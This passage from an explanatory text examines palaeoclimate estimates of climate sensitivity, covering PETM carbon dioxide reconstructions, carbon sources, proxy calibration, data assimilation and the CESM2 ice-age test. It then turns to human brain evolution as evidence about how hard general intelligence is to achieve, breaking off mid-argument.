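About 0.9 °C of this comes from a correction for acidity, which most earlier studies left out. In more acidic water, shells take up more oxygen-18, which makes the water look colder than it was.

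The team compared the map with land temperatures from fossil leaves, pollen and soil minerals that they had not used to make it. The map matched these temperatures well, and better than the simulations alone did, although only a few sites were available. There is still some reason to doubt the narrow range, because an earlier estimate from proxies alone had an uncertainty of 3.4 °C and all the simulations come from a single climate model. Annan and colleagues' work raises the same objection about relying on one model to Tierney's ice-age map.

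Estimating carbon dioxide takes more steps. The boron isotopes give the acidity of the surface water, but water of a given acidity can hold different amounts of carbon dioxide. Researchers therefore need a second property, such as alkalinity, which is roughly the water's capacity to neutralise acid. Shells don't record alkalinity directly. Tierney and colleagues tried a wide range of starting values, then raised the alkalinity by a fixed amount taken from a carbon cycle model, reasoning that a hotter, wetter climate washed more dissolved rock into the sea. They estimated that carbon dioxide rose from 1,120 to 2,020 ppm, or 0.86 of a doubling. Dividing the warming of 5.6 °C by 0.86 gives a sensitivity of 6.5 °C per doubling, with a 95 per cent range of 5.7 to 7.4 °C.

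The size of that range depends on whether the errors in the two carbon dioxide levels are treated as independent. The estimates run from 850 to 1,460 ppm before the event and from 1,550 to 2,630 ppm during it. If the errors were independent, the rise could be anything from less than a tenth of a doubling to 1.6 doublings, and the sensitivity anything from 3.4 °C to an implausible 65 °C. But a mistake about, say, the boron content of ancient seawater would shift both levels in the same direction, so the team calculated them in pairs, which lets most of the shared error cancel. That seems right, though an error that affected only the hot, acidic phase would not cancel.

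Harper, Hönisch and colleagues (2024), in *Long- and short-term coupling of sea surface temperature and atmospheric CO2*, reached a lower figure. They used cores from Shatsky Rise, an underwater plateau in the North Pacific. The plateau was far from land, so its surface water chemistry should be close to the global average, and it was shallow enough for the shells to survive. One of the two cores used for Tierney's carbon dioxide estimate came from a less typical site. Harper's team fitted temperature, acidity and carbon dioxide together in one statistical model and found that carbon dioxide rose from 1,185 to 2,473 ppm.

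The Pacific surface at Harper's site warmed by 5.2 °C, which gave a regional sensitivity of 5.3 °C. When Harper's team combined their carbon dioxide estimate with Tierney's estimate of global warming, the sensitivity was 5.7 °C, with a 95 per cent range of 4.4 to 7.8 °C. The combined estimate is probably better, because a map from 27 places is a stronger basis for global temperature than one Pacific site, and Harper's site is the safer source for carbon dioxide.

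The table pairs the same 5.6 °C of warming with three estimates of carbon dioxide levels. The last row uses levels that a carbon cycle model produced for an earlier study.

| Carbon dioxide estimate | Before (ppm) | During (ppm) | Doublings | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierney and colleagues | 1,120 | 2,020 | 0.86 | 6.5 °C |
| Harper and colleagues | 1,185 | 2,473 | 1.06 | 5.3 °C |
| Earlier carbon cycle model | 870 | 2,200 | 1.34 | 4.2 °C |

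The middle row is below Harper's published 5.7 °C because it uses only the central levels, whereas Harper's team averaged over the periods before and at the peak and used the full spread of possible values. Another study combined the levels in the last row with slightly less warming and got 3.6 °C, well inside the IPCC's range for the present climate. Tierney and colleagues consider a rise of 1.3 doublings unlikely because the model that produced those levels also had to simulate its own sea temperatures and ocean chemistry.

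Accounting for other greenhouse gases would lower all of these figures. Methane lasts only about nine years in the air before it turns into carbon dioxide, so a single burst would have had little lasting effect. But a steady leak over thousands of years could have kept methane levels high, and Harper's team mentions undersea vents as a possible source. If other gases added a fifth as much forcing as carbon dioxide did, the 6.5 °C estimate would fall to 5.4 °C.

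### Zeebe's warning about the proxies

Richard Zeebe, an oceanographer at the University of Hawaii and one of Harper's co-authors, has since questioned this kind of evidence. His conference abstract, *The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum as a Future Analog* (2025), announces an analysis of "pitfalls" in the proxies for acidity and carbon dioxide. The analysis is meant to reconcile the amount of carbon released with both the warming and the response of the sea-floor sediments, which previous work had not managed to do.

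The abstract does not identify the pitfalls or give a corrected level of carbon dioxide, so it provides no basis yet for changing the numbers in the table. One known difficulty is that a foraminifer alters the chemistry of the water where its shell forms, so the boron in the shell reflects the acidity of the water next to the animal as well as that of the open sea. *Boron proxies* (Chalk and Rollion-Bard, 2025) reviews this problem. Researchers correct for it using living species, but the PETM species are extinct.

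With Tierney's starting level, lowering the estimated carbon dioxide peak from 2,020 ppm to 1,800 ppm would raise the sensitivity to 8.2 °C, and raising the peak to 2,500 ppm would lower the sensitivity to 4.8 °C. Sea-floor evidence has tended to indicate smaller carbon releases than boron does. If the boron estimates turn out too high, the warming becomes harder to explain with carbon dioxide alone, and either the climate was extremely sensitive or something else helped to warm it. Zeebe and two colleagues had already argued that carbon dioxide alone was insufficient in their 2009 paper, *Carbon dioxide forcing alone insufficient to explain Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum warming*.

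### Where the carbon came from

The North Atlantic was opening at the time, and volcanoes were erupting on a huge scale. They gave off carbon dioxide, and magma pushing into organic-rich sediments would have baked out more carbon, much of it as methane. Methane frozen into the sea floor may have escaped as the water warmed. Soils and plants could also have lost carbon, and less dead organic matter may have been buried.

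These sources have very different isotope values, from about −70‰ for some methane to about −6‰ for volcanic gas. A small amount of methane can therefore shift the ocean's average as far as a large amount of volcanic carbon:

carbon released = (carbon already present) × (fall in isotope value) / (new isotope value − isotope value of the source)

Suppose the ocean and atmosphere start with 40,000 billion tonnes of carbon at +2‰ and end at −1.5‰. The next table shows how much carbon each source would have to supply, and the climate sensitivity implied if carbon dioxide were estimated only from that amount. It assumes a starting carbon dioxide level of 1,100 ppm, a warming of 5.6 °C, and a third of the carbon remaining in the air. The last assumption follows a 2013 paper from James Hansen's group, *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, which also gives 2.12 billion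 tonnes of carbon for each ppm.

| Source of the carbon | Isotope value | Carbon needed (billion tonnes) | Rise in carbon dioxide (ppm) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane with very little carbon-13 | −70‰ | 2,000 | 320 | 15 °C |
| Baked sediments, or a mixture | −35‰ | 4,200 | 660 | 8 °C |
| Organic matter | −25‰ | 6,000 | 940 | 6 °C |
| Volcanic gas | −6‰ | 31,000 | 4,900 | 2 °C |

The figures are rough, and the share of carbon left in the air would actually vary between rows. But they show why early estimates were so imprecise. The supporting material for *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), another Hansen paper, cites one estimate of about 4 °C based on the isotope shift. A second study concluded only that sensitivity was high, with a large uncertainty because the amount of carbon was poorly known. Using Kozdon's 4.6‰ for the isotope shift instead of 3.5‰ also raises the carbon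 needed in the second row by about a third.

Boron provides a separate way to estimate the amount of carbon released. Earlier boron studies implied very large releases. One found 12,200 billion tonnes, mainly from volcanoes, and another found 14,900 billion tonnes with an average isotope value of −10‰. Harper's team thinks the first study relied too heavily on a site close to the volcanoes. That study also needed the release to continue for more than 50,000 years, longer than most other evidence allows.

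Harper and colleagues found that a carbon cycle model matched their carbon dioxide reconstruction when about 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon were released, 4,100 billion in the first 6,000 years and the rest over the next 140,000. To produce the observed isotope shift, this carbon needed an average isotope value of about −35‰. Volcanic gas alone cannot explain that value, so baked sediments, methane or organic matter must have contributed much of the carbon.

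The amount of carbon the team reports is not fully independent of the amounts others had assumed. To calculate carbon dioxide from acidity, the team needed the change in the ocean's total dissolved carbon, and they took a starting estimate from simulations of earlier release scenarios, including the one with 14,900 billion tonnes. They gave that estimate a wide margin of error, so the boron data could shift the result away from it.

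In *Quantifying net carbon cycle feedbacks across the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum*, Vervoort, Doherty and colleagues (2025) estimated the volcanic emissions, simulated the effects of those emissions alone, and compared the results with the recorded changes in temperature, acidity and isotopes. They attribute the difference to feedbacks. At the start of the event, feedbacks probably released carbon into the air at least as fast as volcanoes did. A mix of volcanic and feedback carbon fits both this result and Harper's, and few researchers now seem to think that all the carbon must have come from one source.

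If volcanoes supplied nearly all of the carbon released, the PETM mainly shows how the climate responds to a release of a given size. If warming itself released a large part of the carbon, a similar response today would add natural carbon to human emissions. Estimates of warming per doubling of CO2 do not account for that risk.

### Whether a warmer planet is more sensitive

A sensitivity of 5.7 or 6.5 °C is about twice the central estimate of 2.8 or 2.9 °C for the present climate. One possible explanation is state dependence, in which each doubling of CO2 causes more warming when the planet is already hot. Friedrich and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern within the glacial cycles.

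Modelling studies suggest that clouds made the PETM climate so sensitive, as Anagnostou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse*. Melting ice can't be the reason, because the PETM world had so little of it. If anything, the lack of ice should have made that climate less sensitive than ours. In the climate model that Tierney's team used, low clouds become scarcer and thinner as carbon dioxide rises, which lets more sunlight reach the surface. The loss accelerates at high carbon dioxide levels. With Eocene continents, the model's sensitivity is 6.6 °C at three times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level and 9.7 °C at six times.

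During the PETM, carbon dioxide rose from about four times the pre-industrial level to about seven, so the model may exaggerate the effect. The method matched simulated temperatures to the proxies regardless of how much carbon dioxide the simulations used, so Tierney's sensitivity estimate of 6.5 °C does not simply repeat the model's own.

The PETM supports state dependence but doesn't show how strong it is. The lower end of Harper's global range is 4.4 °C, which falls within the IPCC's range of 2 to 5 °C for the modern climate. A smaller warm event about 2 million years later gave a similar Pacific sensitivity of 5.1 °C, but with a range of 2.8 to 9.4 °C. Over the six million years around both events, the Pacific sensitivity was 3.5 °C, though moving continents and changing ocean currents probably affected that estimate.

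Harper and colleagues also call the global figure "Earth system sensitivity", whereas Tierney's team treats it as ordinary climate sensitivity. The first name is arguably more accurate, because both studies compare averages over thousands of years, long enough for vegetation and soils to change and feed back on the temperature. Sherwood and colleagues' 150-year measure excludes such slow changes, which may explain some of the gap between 6 and 3 °C.

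Starting from the pre-industrial 280 ppm, CO2 doubles once at 560 ppm and again at 1,120 ppm, which is Tierney's estimate for the start of the PETM. The PETM therefore provides evidence about warming from roughly the third doubling, while warming over the next few decades depends on the first. The PETM estimate of warming per doubling could become relevant if very high emissions continued for centuries, but it is a poor guide to warming by 2100.

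*Ancient Ocean Sediments Reveal Analog to Human-Influenced Warming*, a Columbia University article (Krajick, 2024), presents 5.1 to 5.3 °C as what models forecast for a doubling from today's emissions, but those are Harper's Pacific values for the two ancient events. Bärbel Hönisch, one of the study's authors, says there that estimating the warming at 560 ppm "requires a different model", because the poles had no ice then and the sediments cannot show how long the ocean delays the warming.

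### How fast the carbon came out

Deep-sea sediment builds up slowly and burrowing animals mix it, so a sudden event can look gradual. Published estimates of how long the PETM's onset lasted range from almost instantaneous to tens of thousands of years, according to *A probabilistic assessment of the rapidity of PETM onset*. One paper proposed 13 years, and Zeebe and four colleagues replied in 2014 that it "took millennia, not 13 years". Tierney and colleagues use 3,000 to 10,000 years. The same blurring would limit the trace an industrial civilisation left in rock, and the PETM is often used as a comparison for that trace.

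Harper's estimate for the initial release is 4,100 billion tonnes of carbon over 6,000 years, or about 0.7 billion tonnes a year. According to Eos, people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. Carbon makes up 27 per cent of the gas's weight, so those emissions contained about 650 billion tonnes of carbon. The average was 3.8 billion tonnes a year, between five and six times Harper's rate, and present emissions are well above that average. The ratio would be about 3 if the PETM release took 3,000 years, and about 9 if it took 10,000.

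Published comparisons vary in the same way. A University of Utah press release on Harper's study says people are releasing carbon 4 to 10 times faster than it was released during the PETM. Mei Nelissen, a researcher at the Dutch sea research institute NIOZ, gives a range of 2 to 10 times in Infobae's *Hace 56 millones de años, un aumento abrupto de dióxido de carbono* (2026). The modern release is faster in all of these comparisons, but the carbon emitted by 2019 was only about a ninth of Harper's 5,800 billion tonnes.

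### What carries over to a faster release

The eventual warming depends mostly on how much carbon stays in the air, and much less on how quickly it arrived. A large release at the PETM caused several degrees of warming that lasted for tens of thousands of years, and this is still relevant today even though that release was slower than current emissions. The exact number of degrees is harder to apply to the present because the climate was already hotter when the PETM began.

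Modern carbon emissions should acidify the ocean as the PETM release did, but probably not by the same amount. During the PETM, the concentration of hydrogen ions in surface water about doubled. Over thousands of years, some of the carbon mixes into the deep ocean, and carbonate on the sea floor dissolves and neutralises part of the acid. A release over a few centuries leaves much less time for either process, so the same amount of carbon should acidify the surface more. Jiang, Hu and colleagues expect modern changes in the sea floor to be much faster than those of the PETM, and possibly larger.

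The deep-sea extinction is a less reliable guide to the effects of carbon release today. During the PETM, the carbon had time to reach the sea floor, and many surface species survived. A faster release would put more of the early stress on life near the surface. Ecosystems today also face pressures that did not exist then, such as deforestation and fishing.

Land plants responded quickly even to the slower release. In a finely layered core from the Norwegian Sea, Nelissen's team found that conifers vanished within 300 years of the start of the rapid rise in carbon dioxide. Ferns spread and charcoal became more common, a sign of more fires.

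A 2026 study in *Science*, described in SciTechDaily's *Paleontologists Reconstruct 56-Million-Year-Old Forests*, measured fossil leaf cells from Wyoming. Leaf cells grow into different shapes in sun and shade, so they indicate how dense the forest was. The canopy thickened at first, perhaps because extra carbon dioxide helped the trees grow. 许 (2026) reports in *远古极热事件曾导致森林大幅衰退* that over the next few thousand years leaf area fell by 61 per cent and canopy cover by 35 per cent, and that neither recovered until the event ended. The fossils come from one region, and a change over thousands of years cannot show how forests would cope with similar warming in two centuries.

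Evidence on how fast large ice sheets melt has to come from other periods, because Earth had no large ice sheets during the PETM.

### The slow recovery

The PETM lasted longer than researchers used to think. Earlier estimates ranged from 120,000 to 230,000 years. In 2025, Piedrahita and colleagues, whose work Eos summarises, compared six sediment records and used a statistical test to decide when the carbon isotopes had returned to normal, instead of judging it from noisy curves. They estimated that the PETM lasted almost 269,000 years, including a recovery of more than 145,000 years.

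Over such periods, rock weathering removes most of the extra carbon. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide and slowly dissolves rock, rivers carry the products to the sea, and part of the carbon ends up as carbonate on the sea floor. A hotter, wetter climate speeds up weathering. Jiang, Hu and colleagues found that carbonate became unusually abundant in many places after the event, which they take as a sign of stronger weathering.

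Models that include only the basic processes predict a faster recovery than the one recorded in the rocks, a difference Zeebe calls a conundrum. A slow leak of further carbon would help explain it, and both Harper's and Vervoort's simulations include one. Vervoort's team found that feedbacks removed more carbon than they added during the recovery, but that matching the isotope record still required a small, steady supply of carbon low in carbon-13. They suggest methane as a possible source.

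Vegetation is another candidate. Earlier work suggested that plants and soils lost much of their carbon in the heat and took 70,000 to 100,000 years to regain it. In *Loss of vegetation functions during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, Rogger, Korasidis and colleagues (2025) used a model of evolving plants to test whether the warming was too fast for them to adapt. If it was, the land would have stored less carbon and weathered rock less effectively for much of the event.

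Forecasts of how long the modern disturbance to the carbon cycle will last range from about 3,000 to 165,000 years, according to Eos. Piedrahita's team argues that the PETM supports a longer disturbance than most carbon cycle models predict. This depends on whether the slow carbon leak during the PETM was a response to warming, which could happen again, or came from North Atlantic magma, which has no counterpart today.

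## How much modern data and modelling the reading of past climates needs

Every published estimate of climate sensitivity from past climates depends partly on modern measurements or climate models. Some of these inputs are needed to produce an estimate at all, while others only make it more precise.

### Shells as thermometers

To estimate the temperature recorded in an ancient shell, researchers first measure recent shells from the sea floor, where they know the temperature of the water above. They fit a curve to the results and apply it to older shells. Watkins (2024), in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, calls this extension backwards in time a case of "metrological extension", the philosopher Hasok Chang's term for using a measuring technique beyond the conditions in which people developed it.

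The modern curve affects the size of a past temperature change much more than its direction. In an invented example, the ratio of magnesium to calcium in modern shells falls by 9 per cent for each degree of cooling, and ice-age shells have a ratio 25 per cent lower than modern ones. This implies that the water was about 3 °C colder. If the true figure in the ice age was 6 per cent per degree, the same shells would still imply cooling, but of about 4.6 °C, and any estimate of climate sensitivity based on them would rise by half.

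A calibration curve that is right for modern shells can also mislead when applied to old ones. In the 1950s Cesare Emiliani applied an early oxygen-isotope calibration to deep-sea cores. According to *Stable isotopes in unstable times*, an essay on the blog Extinct, he concluded that equatorial waters had varied by as much as 6 °C over the glacial cycles. But shells become richer in oxygen-18 both when the water is colder and when ice sheets grow, because the ice takes up water that is poor in oxygen-18 and leaves the sea richer in it. Later researchers attributed much of Emiliani's signal to the ice.

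Researchers now try to account for such effects with proxy system models. These start from an assumed climate and simulate the trace it would leave, including how that trace changes before anyone collects it. Watkins argues that this is better than applying a modern correlation to the past without adjustment, although knowledge of the processes is imperfect. Zeebe's doubts about the acidity proxies for the PETM concern this step.

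Some evidence of past temperature needs no shell calibration. The extent of the ice sheets, for example, is enough to show that the planet was much colder. Noble gases in trapped air also give an average ocean temperature, but this estimate relies instead on modern laboratory measurements of how well cold water dissolves xenon and krypton.

### From trapped air to a forcing

The carbon dioxide level in old air is the measurement that depends least on modelling. A laboratory needs modern instruments to measure it, but doesn't need a theory of climate.

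The carbon dioxide and temperature records can be compared without any theory. Carbon dioxide rose from 190 to 284 ppm, which is 0.58 of a doubling, and the world warmed by about 5 °C, which gives 8.6 °C per doubling. Including all of Sherwood and colleagues' forcings lowers the result to 2.4 °C per doubling. A longer record would not help much in separating the effects of carbon dioxide and ice sheets, because the two changed together in every cycle.

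Separating the effects of the gases and the ice requires radiation physics, to calculate the forcing from the gases, and estimates of how much sunlight the ice reflected. Laboratory measurements support the radiation physics very well. The estimates of reflected sunlight depend on models of the ice sheets and the clouds above them, and ruling out high climate sensitivities depends heavily on these estimates.

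### Filling in the map

Data assimilation fills the gaps between proxies by adjusting a prior built from climate model simulations. How much the proxies change the prior depends on the errors in both.

Suppose the simulations give an average ice-age cooling of 4 °C at one site, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a proxy there gives 2 °C, with an error of 1 °C. The method compares the squares of the two uncertainties:

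weight on the proxy = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

new estimate = 4 + 0.8 × (2 − 4) = 2.4 °C

With a proxy error of 4 °C the weight would be only 0.2, and the estimate would stay at 3.6 °C.

The model has more influence in places without proxies. Suppose that in the simulations, each extra degree of cooling at this site goes with an extra half a degree at a remote site where nobody has found a usable core. The estimate of cooling at the first site has dropped by 1.6 °C, so the method lowers the estimate for the remote site by 0.8 °C. The calculation uses no measurements from the remote site, and the link between the two sites comes entirely from the simulations.

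Tierney's team checked their finished ice-age map directly by comparing it with proxies they had left out and with oxygen isotopes in ice cores and cave deposits. Such checks are good evidence where samples exist, but they can't test the map in parts of the ocean far from any sample.

The same team's results give some idea of what assimilation adds. They estimated a global cooling of 5.6 °C (95 per cent range 4.4 to 6.8 °C) from the sea-surface proxies without the full map, and 6.1 °C (5.7 to 6.5 °C) with assimilation. The central value changed by half a degree, while the range shrank to a third of its width. Someone who distrusts the simulations can therefore still accept the large cooling without accepting the narrow range.

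### Correcting for the pattern

Proxies alone cannot supply the correction for where the ice-age ocean cooled. They help to show where the sea was cold, but only an atmosphere model can calculate how that pattern changed clouds and the energy leaving the planet. The correction lowered Cooper and colleagues' ice-age estimate by more than 1 °C.

One of the five atmosphere models, CAM6, is part of a climate model that had failed a test against the ice age. The other four gave a correction in the same direction, so the result does not depend on CAM6. The failed test is still a reason for caution about simulated clouds, and it is also the best example of how past climates can help climate modelling.

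### CESM2 and the ice age that was too cold

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2) is a widely used American climate model. Its earlier versions had climate sensitivities between 2 and 4 °C. In CESM2, the sensitivity rose to between 5 and 6 °C, mainly because of a new treatment of clouds. The exact figure depends on how researchers calculate it.

CESM2 did better than its predecessor on most present-day tests. It simulated the mixture of ice and liquid water in Southern Ocean clouds more realistically, and it reproduced the warming of the twentieth century. The match to twentieth-century warming was weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because its developers had adjusted the way aerosols affect clouds to fit the temperature record. A model that warms too much in response to greenhouse gases can still fit that record if it also cools too much in response to aerosols.

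In the ice age the errors could not cancel in this way. Low greenhouse gas levels and large ice sheets both had a cooling effect, and the total forcing was several times larger than in the modern record. Jiang Zhu, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and colleagues ran CESM2 under these conditions for *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021), and the simulated world cooled by more than 11 °C. Two older versions of the model had matched the proxies reasonably well, according to *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2*, a summary of the comparison.

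In 2022 Zhu's team looked for the cause. They replaced parts of the new cloud treatment with the older versions one at a time, then tried two changes to the new code. To save computing time they used a coarser grid and ran each ice-age simulation for only 100 years, so the standard model was still cooling when its run ended.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years | Climate sensitivity |
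|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Whole older atmosphere | 6.3 °C | 3.7 °C |
| Older turbulence scheme | 8.9 °C | 6.2 °C |
| Older droplet and ice-crystal scheme | 6.3 °C | 4.3 °C |
| Older ice-formation scheme | 5.9 °C | 3.8 °C |
| New schemes, no cap on ice crystals | 6.9 °C | 5.0 °C |
| New schemes, shorter time steps | 8.2 °C | 4.8 °C |
| New schemes, both changes | 6.4 °C | 4.0 °C |

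The turbulence scheme made almost no difference, so the fault lay in how the model formed droplets and ice crystals. Part of the fault was an outdated cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Developers had written it for an older scheme and did not update it when they added a new way for crystals to form. Clouds could therefore gain ice without gaining more crystals, so each crystal grew too large and fell too fast.

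Removing the cap alone produced far too many crystals, in places about ten times as many as observed. The model was also calculating cloud processes only once every 600 seconds. Shortening the step to 75 seconds made the crystal numbers realistic and further reduced the excess cooling. A version with both changes and some minor tuning has a sensitivity of 3.9 °C and reproduces twentieth-century warming about as well as the original. Its clouds respond about a fifth less strongly to aerosols, which probably explains how both versions fit the same record.

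This is an independent test of the cloud schemes, because their developers built them from theory and present-day observations and used no information about the ice age. The test also led to a specific mistake, and there was other evidence that it was a mistake. Researchers studying Arctic clouds, including a co-author of Zhu's 2022 paper, had reported trouble with the same cap.

The comparison still depends on how the proxies were calibrated. Zhu's team judged the models against a cooling of 4.4 to 6.8 °C, estimated from sea-surface proxies using modern calibration curves. The original CESM2 cooled by 11 °C, far outside even the published range of 3 to 7 °C, and the curves would have to understate the true cooling by about half for that result to be right. Errors in the assumed ice sheets are also unlikely to explain the result, because the older atmosphere model cooled by a plausible amount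 with the same ice sheets. The simulations also left out ice-age dust, which would probably have made them even colder.

The calibration matters much more for the repaired model. In a longer run, the model cooled by 6.7 °C and was heading for about 7.3 °C, slightly beyond the proxy range. A different calibration could easily change the result by the few tenths of a degree that determine whether the model passes. Ice-age cooling also doesn't distinguish this repair from others, since several versions in the table cooled by similar amounts with sensitivities from 3.7 to 4.3 °C.

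Once developers have adjusted a model to fit the ice age, they can no longer use the ice age as an independent test of it. They need to test it on a climate they did not use in the adjustment. The original CESM2 was also too warm in simulations of the Pliocene and the early Eocene, so those periods are obvious choices for testing the repaired version.

### Looking for a relation across many models

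If models with high sensitivity generally simulate colder ice ages, researchers can use the relation to estimate the sensitivity of the real climate. They plot each model's sensitivity against its ice-age cooling, fit a line, and see which sensitivity corresponds to the cooling in the proxies:

sensitivity = slope × (ice-age temperature change) + constant + scatter

This is called an emergent constraint. It depends on climate models more explicitly than the sensitivity equation does, and it includes the models' estimates of how feedbacks differ in a cold world. It works only if the scatter is small.

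Renoult, Sagoo and colleagues (2023), in *Causes of the weak emergent constraint on climate sensitivity*, compared models from several generations of an international project that simulates past climates. They found only a weak relationship between a model's climate sensitivity and how much it cooled the tropical sea surface. In the most recent generation, two models with the same sensitivity of 3.6 °C produced cooling of 1.7 and 3.6 °C. Knowing the real cooling would therefore do little to narrow estimates of the real sensitivity.

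The relation also depended heavily on CESM2, which had by far the highest sensitivity and the coldest ice age of its generation of models. With CESM2 included, the correlation between sensitivity and sea-surface temperature reached nearly −0.6 in parts of the tropics. Without it, the strongest tropical correlation was about −0.3 and the global correlation was close to zero. Renoult and colleagues reason that a constraint that depends on one model may not be reliable. CESM2's simulated ice age had also already proved inconsistent with the proxies.

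They trace much of the scatter to differences in how models represent the ice sheets and in how feedbacks change in a cold climate. Two less obvious causes that they checked had a limited effect overall. First, seawater freezes at about −1.8 °C, so a polar sea that is already near freezing cannot cool much more. In a simulation where the world cooled by 11 °C, CESM2's southernmost waters cooled by only about a third of a degree, which weakens the relation near the poles. Second, some simulations stopped before the climate had settled.

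The shortage of models with very high or very low sensitivity was a more serious problem, because noise can easily tilt a line fitted through closely bunched points. By 2022 several groups with high-sensitivity models had delayed or abandoned planned ice-age simulations because they had trouble running them. If those models failed because they grew too cold, the missing results would have been evidence against high sensitivity. Nobody has yet established whether that happened or whether the models failed for ordinary numerical reasons, which would have no bearing on sensitivity.

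Renoult and colleagues suggest using many versions of one model instead, which gives a wide range of sensitivities without the differences between unrelated models. In the CESM2 versions in the table, the correlation between ice-age temperature and sensitivity was −0.93. But a tight relation within one model may not hold in another. In a similar set from a German model, MPI-ESM, versions that cooled by 5.1 to 5.2 °C had sensitivities from 3.7 to 4.8 °C. The CESM2 version with a sensitivity of 3.7 °C cooled by 6.3 °C. Two of the three German runs in that comparison crashed before they finished, so the comparison is only rough.

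The relation is stronger for the warm Pliocene, even though its temperatures are less certain. But the simulations assume a carbon dioxide level close to today's. If the lower carbon dioxide values from Allan Hills applied to the warm interval, the method would underestimate sensitivity.

### When agreement between proxies counts

Even if no single proxy is free of modern assumptions, agreement between several can be good evidence. Martin Vezér, a philosopher whose work Watkins discusses, argues that different kinds of proxy would be unlikely to agree on a claim about past climate if the claim were false. He counts two sources as independent when the conclusions drawn from them do not need the same assumptions.

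Watkins observes that palaeoclimatologists generally calibrate each proxy against modern instruments and do not adjust one proxy to fit another. Adjusting tree rings to match sediments, for example, might make both look more precise, but their later agreement would mean little. Keeping them separate also prevents an error in one from spreading unnoticed to the other. She does not claim that scientists keep them separate for these reasons, or that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and she leaves open what kind of independence such arguments need.

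All the proxies share the instrumental record as a starting point, but this is a minor problem because thermometer errors are tiny compared with an ice-age cooling. A shared assumption about the past is a bigger problem. If two shell methods both assume that a species always lived at the same depth, and it moved, they can agree and both be wrong. Agreement between shells and noble gases is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two measurements on the same shells.

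Data assimilation loses some of this separation because it combines the proxies with each other and with a model to produce one map. Tierney's team calibrated each kind of proxy separately and also ran the assimilation with one kind at a time, so others can check whether the different kinds agree before they are combined. Each of those runs still started from the same simulations.

The Extinct essay takes up a broader view held by philosophers of measurement, including Wilson and Boudinot, that measuring anything means building a model of how the instrument's reading relates to the quantity of interest. Even an ordinary thermometer needs such a model, so demanding evidence free of all models would exclude the modern temperature record as well as the ancient one. It is more useful to ask whether the model behind a measurement contains the assumption being tested.

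### How much independence is left

A calculation that counts only the ice-age greenhouse gases gives an upper limit on climate sensitivity of 6.4 °C for a cooling of 5 °C, if feedbacks were as strong then as they are now. This calculation needs calibrated proxies but no climate model. It doesn't give a lower limit, because that would require knowing how large the other forcings could have been.

This ceiling is too high to exclude CESM2's original sensitivity. The evidence against CESM2 was its response to the ice sheets and greenhouse gases together, which only a full simulation could show. Narrowing the range to something like 2.1 to 4.0 °C takes still more modelling, along with the evidence from modern warming and clouds.

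The strongest defensible claim is that evidence from past climates, which a model's developers did not use, can show that the model is wrong under forcings much larger than any in the thermometer record. Interpreting that evidence requires shell chemistry and radiation physics, but neither relies on CESM2's cloud scheme, so the scheme could fail the test. An ice-age estimate of climate sensitivity that has been corrected for the pattern effect is less independent, because it is partly based on simulated clouds. Using it to judge whether models simulate clouds correctly would be partly circular.

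## The evolution of human intelligence as an earlier instance of intelligence arising

Human evolution produced general intelligence, the ability to handle a very wide range of mental tasks, without a designer. It did so in a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible. It is much harder to learn from the human case how difficult general intelligence was to evolve, and the argument that engineers can build it depends on that difficulty.

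### What the fossils record

The evidence consists mainly of fossil skulls and stone tools. Researchers measure the space inside a skull by scanning it or taking a cast. A chimpanzee's skull holds about 400 cubic centimetres. Most skulls of *Australopithecus*, upright apes that lived in Africa between about 4 and 2 million years ago, hold between 400 and 550. *Homo erectus*, which appeared almost 2 million years ago, ranged from about 600 to well over 1,000, and people today average roughly 1,350. The oldest widely accepted stone tools are about 2.6 million years old, hand axes go back about 1.75 million years, and the earliest known fossils of our own species are about 300,000 years old. Many of these dates come from volcanic ash and rely on the decay of potassium into argon, which researchers also use to date the Allan Hills ice.

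Brain volume roughly tripled in about 3 million years, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from an Indonesian island, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and seems to have made stone tools. Researchers cannot use modern samples to calibrate skulls as a measure of intelligence, as they do with shells for climate, because even among living people brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence test scores.

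Fossils also don't preserve a brain's wiring or show what its owner wanted or could work out. A hand axe is evidence that its maker could plan several steps ahead, but not that the maker could talk. Whether evolution is a guide to the goals of trained AI is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes more from living people than from fossils. The early record would not have given much warning of human intelligence, either. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that four or five million years ago nobody would have expected our small-brained ancestors to lead to a species that sequences genomes.

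### The argument from blind evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the prospects for AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this kind of argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
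3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The third step has some appeal, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of the selection was driven by other pressures, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Larger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often worked against them. Engineers can avoid these problems, and they can power a computer from the mains without recreating the chemistry of the cell.

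Still, Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since good engineers might solve problems that evolution could not.

A second version of the argument replaces the third step with a specific method, rerunning something like evolution on fast computers. Both versions need the second step, and Shulman and Bostrom's main objection applies to it.

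### Why one success is weak evidence

Suppose a universe contains a billion planets with life. The planets are either all of an easy type, where intelligence evolves on half of them, or all of a hard type, where it evolves on one in a million. Nobody knows which type they are.

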